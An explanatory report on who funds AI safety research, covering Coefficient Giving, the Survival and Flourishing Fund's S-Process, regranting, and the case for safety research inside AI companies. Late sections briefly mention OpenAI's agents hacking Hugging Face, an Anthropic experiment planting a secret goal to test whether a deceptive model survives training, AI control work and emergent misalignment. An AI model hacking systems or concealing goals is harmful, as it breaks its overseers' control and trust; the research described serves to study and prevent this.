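# Who pays for AI safety research: foundations, AI companies and the attempts to combine them

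## Where the money for AI safety research comes from

AI safety research is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of it is technical, such as finding out whether a model pursues goals its developers never intended. The field also includes evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, and research on policy and governance. Researchers work in nonprofit institutes, universities, government bodies and the companies that build the systems. Large private donors and those companies provide most of the money, and governments provide a smaller amount.

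Every funding total depends on how AI safety is defined, and there is no agreed definition. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, covers only research on the risks of advanced AI, especially existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival). It leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. One commenter on the survey wanted to narrow the term "AI safety" further, to a branch of research and development, and to use another label for campaigning or policy-making against the same risks. Funders follow no common rule, and many of the figures below include career grants and advocacy as well as research.

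### What the payer gets back

A grant is a gift for a stated purpose. The funder receives reports on the work but owns nothing in return. An equity investment buys a share in a company, so the investor profits if the company gains value and may also get a vote on how its managers run it. A research contract buys a particular piece of work, and its terms usually specify who owns the results and who may publish them. A donation of computing time lets researchers use processors to train and test models. The donor gets no claim on the research, though a chip-maker may gain users who know its equipment.

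Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research, also invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. By default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online charitable funding platform Manifund. This is meant to leave Coefficient with no financial interest in companies that the policy work it funds would affect.

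Computing time is harder to value than cash. In October 2026 the chip-maker NVIDIA committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents, a figure that depends on the price assigned to an hour of machine time. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, and his wife Lori have bought computing time from the cloud company CoreWeave and donated it to universities and nonprofits for scientific and AI research. These purchases also bring revenue to CoreWeave, in which NVIDIA is a major investor. Observer valued the gifts at $108.3 million by mid-May 2026.

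### From two institutes to a billion-dollar funder

The first organisations devoted to AI safety were small and relied largely on donations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 under another name, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel was an early donor. Judging from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, his giving in the area seems to have stopped by 2016. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the whole field spent only about $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at MIRI and FHI.

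In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for a worldwide research programme (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). FLI held a competition for about $6 million of this. Nearly 300 applicants entered and 37 projects won funding, on subjects ranging from learning human preferences by observation to the control of autonomous weapons.

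Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) followed the competition closely. It reviewed the first applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that $6 million would not cover all the good proposals, and added $1,186,000. This money was more useful than the sum suggests because FLI had to spend Musk's gift evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, which made it hard to use the whole budget if it backed any shorter projects. About £1 million of the combined money went to FHI and a sister institute at Cambridge, according to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

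These sums were small even by academic standards. FLI advised its finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this might be one reason some strong groups withdrew and relatively few of the winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind today's systems.

AI Impacts estimates that spending rose to $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. These estimates count money in the year the work was done, not the year the funding was announced, so none of the FLI grants appear before 2016. The figure for companies is a rough one that assumes $300,000 per researcher for a handful of researchers at Google and at OpenAI, which had started as a nonprofit in December 2015.

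Open Philanthropy became the main funder over the next few years. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that holds the charitable money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy researched and recommended the grants. In 2016 it made AI safety a focus area and gave $5.5 million to launch a centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its total for the field was then around $7.5 million, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn became the second large donor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019. The FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million in 2022 before the exchange behind it went bankrupt.

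Funding for AI safety research has risen steeply since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but it is hard to say how steeply because the counts disagree. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts $111 million from the main grant programmes in 2024, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The funder's own figure for that year, given in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The overview used public grants databases, and Coefficient's is known to omit large grants, which may explain part of the gap. Different definitions probably explain more of it.

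By its own count, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), dated March, cautioned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically during the year, but in August alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, exceeds the survey's total for the whole field two years earlier. Coefficient says it is moving quickly mainly because its staff now think that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and because they expect many new donors and want organisations to be ready to use those donors' money well.

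### The main funders in 2025 and 2026

The table follows the bulletin as Manifund updated it on 1 November 2026. The last column gives the basis for each 2026 figure, because few of these figures record money already paid out.

| Funder and origin of its money | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (mainly Moskovitz and Tuna) | $409M | $1B | Its own forecast |
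| OpenAI Foundation (shares in OpenAI) | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | $200M | Target in hiring material, since removed |
| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | $30M | $100M | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation (over a dozen donors) | no figure | $100M | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn; also Moskovitz in 2026) | $35M | $64M | Expected payments linked to its main round |
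| Lightcone Commons (several donors) | $0 | $45M | Expected size of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (several donors) | about $15M | $40M | Private communication to Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation with outside funders) | $0 | $11M | Projection from grants so far |
| GTR AI Safety Fund (Jan Beckers, a German investor) | no figure | about $10M | Estimate from a pledge of €50M over three to seven years |
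| Manifund (donors on its platform) | $6M | $8M | Projection from donations so far |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Roughly the balance its predecessor had left |

The columns add up to about $566 million and $1.85 billion, but neither sum is the amount that reached researchers that year.

The OpenAI Foundation shows why. The nonprofit, which controls OpenAI's company and owns a large share of it, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". It uses that term for defences against biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Five months later it had not published a list of recipients. The $250 million in the table is Manifund's guess based on that announcement, and part of it may pay for work outside a strict definition of AI safety. Across all the Foundation's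 programmes, Manifund cites press reports of over $750 million in approved grant agreements and nearly $200 million paid out by late September, and a writer could quote either figure as what the Foundation "gave".

A recommended grant is even less certain than an approved one. SFF announced $64.58 million in recommended grants on 30 September 2026, but by mid-October the total had fallen to $63.13 million and the fund had publicly withdrawn one of the grants.

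Some entries are little better than informed guesses. The bulletin lists the Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 giving as $40 million, based on a private communication. *Trace*, a database also published by Manifund, lists $25 million for the same fund and year, though that figure may cover only part of the year. Manifund labels its totals for non-reporting funds as best guesses.

Some money is also counted twice. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. Moskovitz's money appears under Coefficient, and again in the 2026 rows for SFF and Lightcone Commons if any of it went through Coefficient. The Long-Term Future Fund put most of its last money into the first Lightcone round, so that money may also appear in two rows. Manifund thinks the double counting does not change the broad picture, which seems right given the size of the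 largest entries.

The remaining question is whether the $1 billion is all for AI, which matters more than all the other corrections together. The bulletin describes it as Coefficient's allocation to catastrophic risks, which include engineered pandemics and other dangers as well as AI. If so, the table overstates the money for AI. But Coefficient's own statements suggest that the full amount is for AI. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected around $1 billion "in AI grantmaking" from Good Ventures alone, and the September post counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately. The 2025 entry does mix causes, because $85 million of the $409 million comes from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own $351 million is therefore probably the better number for AI safety in that year.

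Even so, the 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with the organisation's total. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion this year across all its causes, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), and about half of that goes to GiveWell's global health charities (The Next Web, 2026). If over $1 billion also went to AI, nothing would remain for biosecurity or farm animals, both of which Coefficient funds. The most likely explanation is that the AI figure counts commitments, some of which run for years, such as the more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research. The $1 billion is therefore best read as money committed, mostly or wholly to AI, rather than money spent in 2026.

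### Funders of "beneficial AI"

The table leaves out most of the established American foundations, though several spend a good deal on AI. Coefficient, SFF and most of the other funders listed give chiefly because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations belong mainly to a second group, which wants AI to serve the public and pays for work on its effects on rights, jobs and democratic institutions, or for its use in science and health. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund also belonged to this group. The LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman helped to launch it in 2017 with $10 million, and it backed research on bias and accountability.

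Schmidt Sciences belongs to both groups. Its AI2050 fellowships support research that is socially useful but hard to fund, and its wider AI portfolio, according to Manifund, tends towards beneficial uses and faster progress in AI. The table counts only its safety programme, at $10 million for 27 projects in 2025. General foundations sometimes make small grants for AI safety too. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from different countries. The later grant came from the foundation's budget for democracy, rights and governance.

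The two groups overlap, and an evaluation of whether a chatbot harms teenagers could fit either. But a foundation of the second kind could double its spending on AI without adding a dollar to research on catastrophic risk, so merging the two groups' budgets into one figure for "AI safety" is misleading.

### Beside the industry's own spending

Funding for AI safety research has risen from under $2 million to well over $1 billion in twelve years, but it is still small next to the budget of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses grew by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same months of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). That implies a nine-month total of about $18.8 billion, around ten times what all thirteen funders expect to give in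 the full year. The total includes the cost of serving paying customers as well as training new models, so it does not measure spending on research, but it does show how large a sum these companies could in principle draw on.

The funders' table omits what AI companies spend on their own safety research. In 2023, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* roughly estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture, together spent $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the number of safety staff by an average salary and doubled the result to cover overheads and computing. The companies have grown so much since then that only the method is still useful.

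Research groups often take money from several of these sources. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies weaknesses in AI systems, listed its main backers for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). They include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, as well as the AI Safety Fund, which has support from an association of frontier developers. Although groups mix funding in practice, there are four main views on who ought to pay.

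One view is that independent foundations should pay, because they have no AI product to sell and can support work that no customer or voter has asked for. A second is that AI companies should pay, because they have the models, computers and revenue, and their systems create the risk. A third is that companies should be able to raise money from investors if the law binds them to a mission, so that commercial success funds safety without displacing it. A fourth is that the money should come from governments, or from funds under wider control, because neither a few wealthy donors nor the companies answer to the people who would be harmed.

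## The case for independent foundations, and how they choose what to fund

The first argument for funding AI safety research through independent foundations is that companies tend to do less of it than society would want. Suppose a team discovers a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its users. Once the team publishes the method, it cannot charge people for reading about it, and any developer, regulator or customer can use it without leaving less for others. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. A company that pays for one bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefit, so it has less reason to pay. The company could keep the discovery secret, but then other developers' models would stay as dangerous as before.

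Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal to wealthy donors, says there is "often little commercial incentive" to produce public data on AI progress. Coefficient therefore funds Epoch AI, a research group whose figures the British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited. There is similarly little incentive to train researchers, because they can take a job with a competitor. Coefficient supports MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and MATS reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Some of them work at AI companies, which get trained staff at a donor's expense.

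Other safety work fits the argument less well. Coefficient also funded Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code does what it should. Theorem started as a research nonprofit and is now a start-up backed by the accelerator Y Combinator, so its investors presumably expect customers to pay. Some safety research can evidently be sold, so a foundation that wants to use its money well has to identify the work that customers won't pay for.

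Supporters of foundations also say that governments move slowly and that a donor can back an idea before any public agency has a programme for it. Coefficient's record partly supports this. It funded early work at Redwood Research on AI control, meaning safety measures that hold even if a model tries to defeat them, and the UK AI Security Institute now does the same kind of research. It also paid for Percy Liang's group at Stanford to create Cybench, a test of models' hacking ability that evaluators now use before companies release new models. These cases show that donors sometimes act before governments, but they are limited evidence because nobody knows how soon governments would have acted without the donors. Foundations can be slow too. SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September.

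The strongest argument for independent foundations is that a group that tests a company's models or investigates its mistakes needs income that the company cannot cut off. With Coefficient funding his organisation, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, was able to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some funders also restrict whose money they accept. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. General foundations value independence too. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) aims to give $100 million by 2031 to "independent institutions" working on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. Groups that take no money from AI companies still depend on their donors, and in this field they often have only one.

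### The claim that outside donors can do two to five times better

Coefficient says in its appeal that when donors other than Good Ventures ask for advice, it can typically recommend grants that are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding".

"Marginal" here means the last grant that Good Ventures still thinks worth making. If it ranked every possible AI safety grant from best to worst and paid for them in order until its budget ran out, the marginal grant would be the last one funded, and a little more money would go to something about as good. Coefficient is therefore comparing an outside donor's grant with the weakest one Good Ventures makes. Good Ventures' average grant may be much better than its marginal one, and perhaps better than what the outside donor is offered.

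Coefficient gives several reasons why there may be better grants that Good Ventures has not already made. One reason is that Good Ventures chooses to stay out of some areas. For example, certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit it. In policy work, the donor's identity also affects how people receive a group, so a right-of-centre group gains from having right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy gains from European ones. Outsiders may also see things that Coefficient's staff miss. Coefficient admits that it was slow to recognise the rising value of technical safety work and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding it.

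Many of Coefficient's top grantees also want to take only a minority of their money from any one source. A dollar from somebody else can then let a group accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. It is tempting to say that this match doubles the outside donor's impact, but Good Ventures' dollar would probably have done some good elsewhere. Let *v* be the value of a dollar at the matched group, measured against a dollar at Good Ventures' margin. The group receives two dollars, worth 2*v*, and Good Ventures gives up a marginal grant worth 1. The outside donor's dollar has therefore added:

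2*v* − 1

If the group is as good as the marginal grant, *v* is 1 and the match adds nothing. If the group is one and a half times as good, the donor's dollar is worth 2, and if it is three times as good, the dollar is worth 5. Matching could therefore produce Coefficient's whole range even if no group is five times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant.

Coefficient also argues that the whole field is short of money. It estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion for climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave for AI safety in 2024. This shortage may be a good reason to give, but it cannot explain the multiple, because it makes Good Ventures' next dollar more valuable too.

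The claim is hard to check. Coefficient published no calculation, and there is no agreed unit for measuring how much good a piece of safety research does. Outsiders cannot see which grant was marginal or what Coefficient recommended to other donors. Coefficient's staff judged both sides of the comparison and were trying to recruit donors when they published it.

The margin has probably also moved since then. Coefficient expects to commit about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, so it may now be making grants that it would once have turned down. The essay *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026) reports that Coefficient has become less strict in global health, where it cut its funding threshold this year from 2,000 times its benchmark to 1,000 times. A lower threshold makes the marginal grant weaker, which raises an outside donor's multiple even if the donor's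 own options are no better. Coefficient's reasons for expecting some advantage are plausible, but the numbers are best treated as an informed opinion from October 2025.

### Investigation by staff, and the grant to Resolution

Most of the money in this field goes to groups that paid staff have investigated. A grantmaker finds a promising group, questions its leaders, studies its plans and budget, and recommends an amount. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The process can be very quick. Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days after the first conversation.

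Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks. Resolution, a nonprofit set up in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving, works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Its researchers combine mathematical theory with experiments, and they plan to have AI systems do part of the theoretical work. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the best models can now make real progress on theory. Resolution hopes to find either methods that justify more confidence in a system's alignment or evidence of why alignment is hard.

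The money will pay for researchers and computing. Resolution offers salaries well above those at nonprofits and universities, though it cannot match the shares that AI companies give their staff. It needs computing power to run AI systems on theoretical problems and to do small and medium-sized experiments, but it plans no large training runs.

The base grant is $108 million of the $160 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs, so about a third of the total may never be paid. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) puts the full amount at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit.

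Resolution announced the grant in the second week of July, so the first conversation must have taken place by the end of May, before the nonprofit was set up. Coefficient had no results from the organisation to assess, and must have relied mainly on its view of Irving, his colleagues and their plan. Making part of the grant conditional limits the loss if hiring goes badly, but offers less protection if hiring goes well and the research produces nothing useful.

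### Open calls and the search for founders

When a foundation's staff investigate potential grants themselves, the process favours people they already know or can easily find. An open call for proposals gives strangers a chance. The funder describes the work it wants, sets rules and a deadline, and chooses among the applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, for example, invited individuals and organisations anywhere in the world to send expressions of interest by 25 January 2026.

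Funders need people to review applications. Grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, offered $1 million this year and received 581 applications. Its reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and the money went to 33 projects, at an average of about $30,000 each. About 6% of applicants received funding, and the other 94% spent time on proposals that the round didn't fund.

The largest funders mostly avoid reviewing open applications. Of the five with the biggest expected budgets for 2026 in Manifund's digest, only Coefficient had an open call on 1 November. The OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money, Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic accepts emails but does not answer most proposals. A researcher without contacts can apply to many funders, but mainly smaller ones.

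Open calls also depend on somebody having thought of the right project. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says most of the activities it wants to see have no significant project working on them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include advice on AI policy in countries the field has neglected, and software to protect AI development from theft and sabotage. Coefficient's staff have responded by deciding which projects should exist and looking for people to start them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, this takes far more staff time per dollar granted than other methods. Coefficient closed an open call to free up time for it, though it would have preferred to do both.

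Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched on 9 September 2026, combines an open call with this search for founders. Coefficient publishes a list of initiatives it wants to fund, and anyone who would like to start an AI safety organisation can express interest. It hopes in particular to attract staff from frontier AI companies, many of whom it thinks could do more good by starting their own projects. The funding tiers take their names from venture capital:

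| Tier | Funding |
|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more |

There is no deadline, but Coefficient may stop taking submissions if too many arrive. It automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-generated. The top tier's upper figure is remarkably high for a call to founders, exceeding everything that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round.

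### Regranting and small, fast grants

Regranting moves funding decisions from the funder's staff to chosen individuals, who each get a budget and can make grants without asking a committee. A researcher who knows one area of the field may notice a talented student long before a foundation would, and a $20,000 grant hardly justifies weeks of investigation. The weakness is that one person can release the money out of enthusiasm or friendship alone.

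Manifund runs its regranting in public, which gives outsiders some chance to object. Its regrantors decide independently, and applicants can receive money within days. In the first ten months of 2026, donors gave $7.05 million through the platform to about 167 projects, a total that includes both donors' direct gifts and grants chosen by regrantors. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 Manifund fund that aims to decide within about a week. Resolution, a Coefficient grantee, also has a small regranting budget, so it will pass a little of Coefficient's money on to others.

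BlueDot Impact also makes grants with money from other funders, but its own staff choose the recipients. Its Rapid Grants are worth up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot answers in five days on average. Career Transition Grants, for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, are worth up to $200,000, and decisions take 12 days. Coefficient handed its career grants programme to BlueDot in September.

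By 1 November BlueDot had made 1,276 grants, nearly all of them this year, worth $9.15 million in total and about $7,200 on average. At that size a mistake costs little, and a quick answer may matter more to the applicant than a careful one. But small grants account for very little of the field's money. Coefficient's grant to Resolution is worth more than 17 times all of BlueDot's grants combined.

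SFF uses a form of regranting to get money out before its main round. About 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for Speculation Grants. A project that receives one is guaranteed a full evaluation later, so the quick decisions can be compared with the slower ones. In 2025 the quick grants exceeded the later recommendations by a total of $0.59 million, out of about $6.7 million already paid out. The Center for AI Safety, for instance, had been awarded $433,911 when the full evaluation recommended $289,000. This suggests the quick grants were rarely much too generous, though the people making them and the later evaluators may overlook the same things.

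### How the S-Process works

For its full evaluation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", which calculates one set of grants from the judgements of several evaluators, called Recommenders. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the version that twelve Recommenders used that year to advise Jaan Tallinn, then the only donor.

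For every application, each evaluator first estimates a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do, given how much the applicant has received so far. The curve usually slopes downwards, because the first dollars pay for the applicant's most important work and later ones for less urgent work. Evaluators discuss their estimates and revise them during the round.

The donor then draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much the donor values letting each one direct the next dollar. A donor who trusts one evaluator most can start that person's curve higher and let it fall so that others also have a say.

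Software then allocates the budget in small portions. Each portion goes to the evaluator whose curve is currently highest, and then to the application that evaluator currently rates highest. An application's rating falls as it receives money from any evaluator. When the budget runs out, the donor reviews the result and can change the amounts.

An invented example makes this easier to follow. A donor has $600,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben. A research lab, a policy group and a training course have applied. To keep the sums short, the money moves in blocks of $100,000. Ana and Ben score the value of each successive block as follows:

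| Block received by the applicant | Ana: lab | Ana: policy group | Ana: course | Ben: lab | Ben: policy group | Ben: course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Second | 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The donor trusts Ana a little more than Ben. The donor values letting Ana direct successive blocks at 10, 9, 7, 5 and 3, and letting Ben direct them at 8, 6, 4 and 2. The six highest values are 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, so Ana directs four blocks and Ben directs two.

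| Block | Who directs it | That evaluator's two best options | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana (10) | Lab 10, policy group 7 | Lab |
| 2 | Ana (9) | Lab 8, policy group 7 | Lab |
| 3 | Ben (8) | Course 9, policy group 5 | Course |
| 4 | Ana (7) | Policy group 7, lab 6 | Policy group |
| 5 | Ben (6) | Course 6, policy group 4 | Course |
| 6 | Ana (5) | Lab 6, policy group 4 | Lab |

The lab gets $300,000, the course $200,000 and the policy group $100,000. If the donor then learns that the policy group has just raised enough money elsewhere, it might keep that $100,000 for another round.

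The course does well because Ben likes it very much, even though Ana thinks it is worthless. If the software had averaged the two evaluators' scores, the course would have received only $100,000, and the policy group, which both evaluators quite like, would have received $200,000. Swapping how much the donor trusts Ana and Ben would also change the result, giving each applicant $200,000.

SFF's actual results show the same effect of strong support from a few people. In 2025 it ran a Main Track with six evaluators, and a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track with three each. It recommended $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with $1.561 million coming through the Freedom Track and only $46,000 through the Main Track. It recommended $754,000 for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, all through the Main Track.

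This helps unusual projects that a committee might reject or fund only half-heartedly. But one person's strong doubts have little effect if somebody else is enthusiastic, which is a serious weakness when the doubt is that a project will do harm. SFF offsets this slightly with a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which uses the average of everyone's curves. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025.

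The curves can also show where more money would go. In the example, a seventh block would go to Ben, who would give it to the policy group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) uses the real curves to show where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone. With $5 million more, SecureBio would have received another $780,000 and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, another $220,000. With $15 million more instead, SecureBio would have received another $950,000 and METR another $1.21 million. The evaluators evidently thought that SecureBio had an urgent but limited need, and that METR could use a lot of money at a somewhat lower value per dollar.

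This list is more useful to an outside donor than Coefficient's multiple because the list gives the organisations and the amounts. It leaves out the scores, however, so it does not show how much better one grant would be than another.

### The 2026 round

SFF expected to recommend between $14 million and $28 million in its main 2026 round. It recommended $63.13 million, in 115 grants to 114 organisations, according to Manifund. The average grant was about $549,000. Most of the growth came from its new second donor, Moskovitz, whose share was $29.03 million. Tallinn's share was $34.10 million.

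The money was divided very differently from the plan. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned for the Main Track, with its six evaluators, to direct $10 million to $20 million, and for the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million. It said the Main Track's budget was larger because that track covered the widest range of values.

| Source of the recommendation | Amount recommended in 2026 |
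|---|---|
| Freedom Track | $31.22M |
| Main Track | $13.49M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $10.40M |
| Fairness Track | $8.02M |

The Freedom Track therefore directed about half of all the money. It had also gone far over its estimate in 2025, when it directed $13.99 million. The most likely explanation is that the donors trusted its evaluators more than the planned budgets implied. In the S-Process, the donors' curves determine how much money a panel controls, regardless of how many people are on it. SFF does not publish these curves.

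The fund has admitted that the round also went badly in some ways. In an account published on 9 September by Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, wrote that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty", angered some evaluators and delayed decisions. The company did not carry through some grants that the evaluators had recommended. It also says that it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. The company can therefore stop a grant too, which the description of evaluators, curves and a donor's final decision leaves out.

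Part of the confusion concerned a new panel of nine outside organisations. The company asked them for a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. This looks like an attempt to stop one enthusiastic evaluator from outweighing everyone else's doubts. The company now says that the panel's opinions were never binding and that its own earlier messages were wrong to say the panel could approve or veto grants.

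Even without a veto, the panel is in an awkward position. Four of its members are publicly known: the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. SFF had recommended grants to the first three in 2025, including $919,000 for FAR.AI and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. These organisations know the field well, which is presumably why the company asked them, but they also have reason to want money from the same donors as the applicants they were judging.

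Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-Process, is now trying to improve on it. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he says he wants a system that requires less trust and lets people give without building their own foundation. His Lightcone Commons uses a calculation similar to the S-Process's but aims to run a round every month, and it lets some invited grantors pay applicants at once and recover the money from the next round. It charges donors 5% on top of their grants, of which 2% pays the evaluators. The first round was due to produce recommendations around 23 October. By 1 November, at least one applicant had announced a grant, but Lightcone Commons had not published a list of recipients.

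## The case for research paid for by AI companies

The case for safety research inside AI companies starts with access to unreleased models. A foundation can pay for most of what a researcher needs, but not for that access. Supporters add that the companies have far more computing power than anyone else, can pay enough to keep scarce researchers, and can quickly apply what they find to their products.

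### Access to models and training data

How much a researcher can learn about a model depends on what the developer lets them see. A customer sees only the model's answers. A researcher with the weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, can examine its inner workings or train it further. The training data may show where a bad behavior came from. Early access also leaves time to fix problems before release.

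Anthropic exists partly to do safety research on the largest models, and its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for this work. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI (in which a model corrects its own answers against written principles), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of it.

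An experiment that Vox described in July 2023 shows what a researcher can do with this access. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was working on a version of the company's model, Claude, with an open goal of giving helpful answers and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training method, which teaches a model from people's judgements of its answers, and check whether the secret goal survived. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, warned that the training might always remove it. Hubinger replied that even that result would be hard to interpret, because the team might not have tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. An ordinary customer could not have run the experiment, because it requires retraining the model.

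Kaplan told Vox that a lack of experiments on frontier models was holding safety research back. Vox noted that this is a convenient belief for a company that wants to raise billions of dollars. If Kaplan is right, safety researchers need access to frontier models, but it doesn't follow that they need to work for a developer, or that the world needed another developer. Anthropic admits that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous systems. *The Checklist*, an essay written from inside the company, says that Anthropic's safety work also suffers if the company runs short of computing power or botches a major training run. A company that must stay at the frontier to study it therefore has a safety argument for racing its competitors.

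Much safety research needs no frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants of the Alignment Project, whose subjects include game theory and computational complexity. Other work needs a model that researchers can alter, but not the best one. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that publishes the weights of some of its models, lists several examples in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). They include studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones, and testing whether a model's safeguards survive retraining meant to remove them. Anyone can now download models more capable than the one Kaplan had in 2023, so some experiments no longer require a job at a developer.

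OpenAI accepts this division of labour. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which it published in February 2026, claims "a unique position" for the company in work that depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power. It also concedes that developers have no advantage in many kinds of useful research.

Developers can give outsiders access too. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to let an external organisation evaluate its models, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face hack without joining OpenAI. But the developer decides who gets access and can later withdraw it. The need for access is a strong reason to do some research in cooperation with a developer, but a much weaker reason for the developer to employ the researchers.

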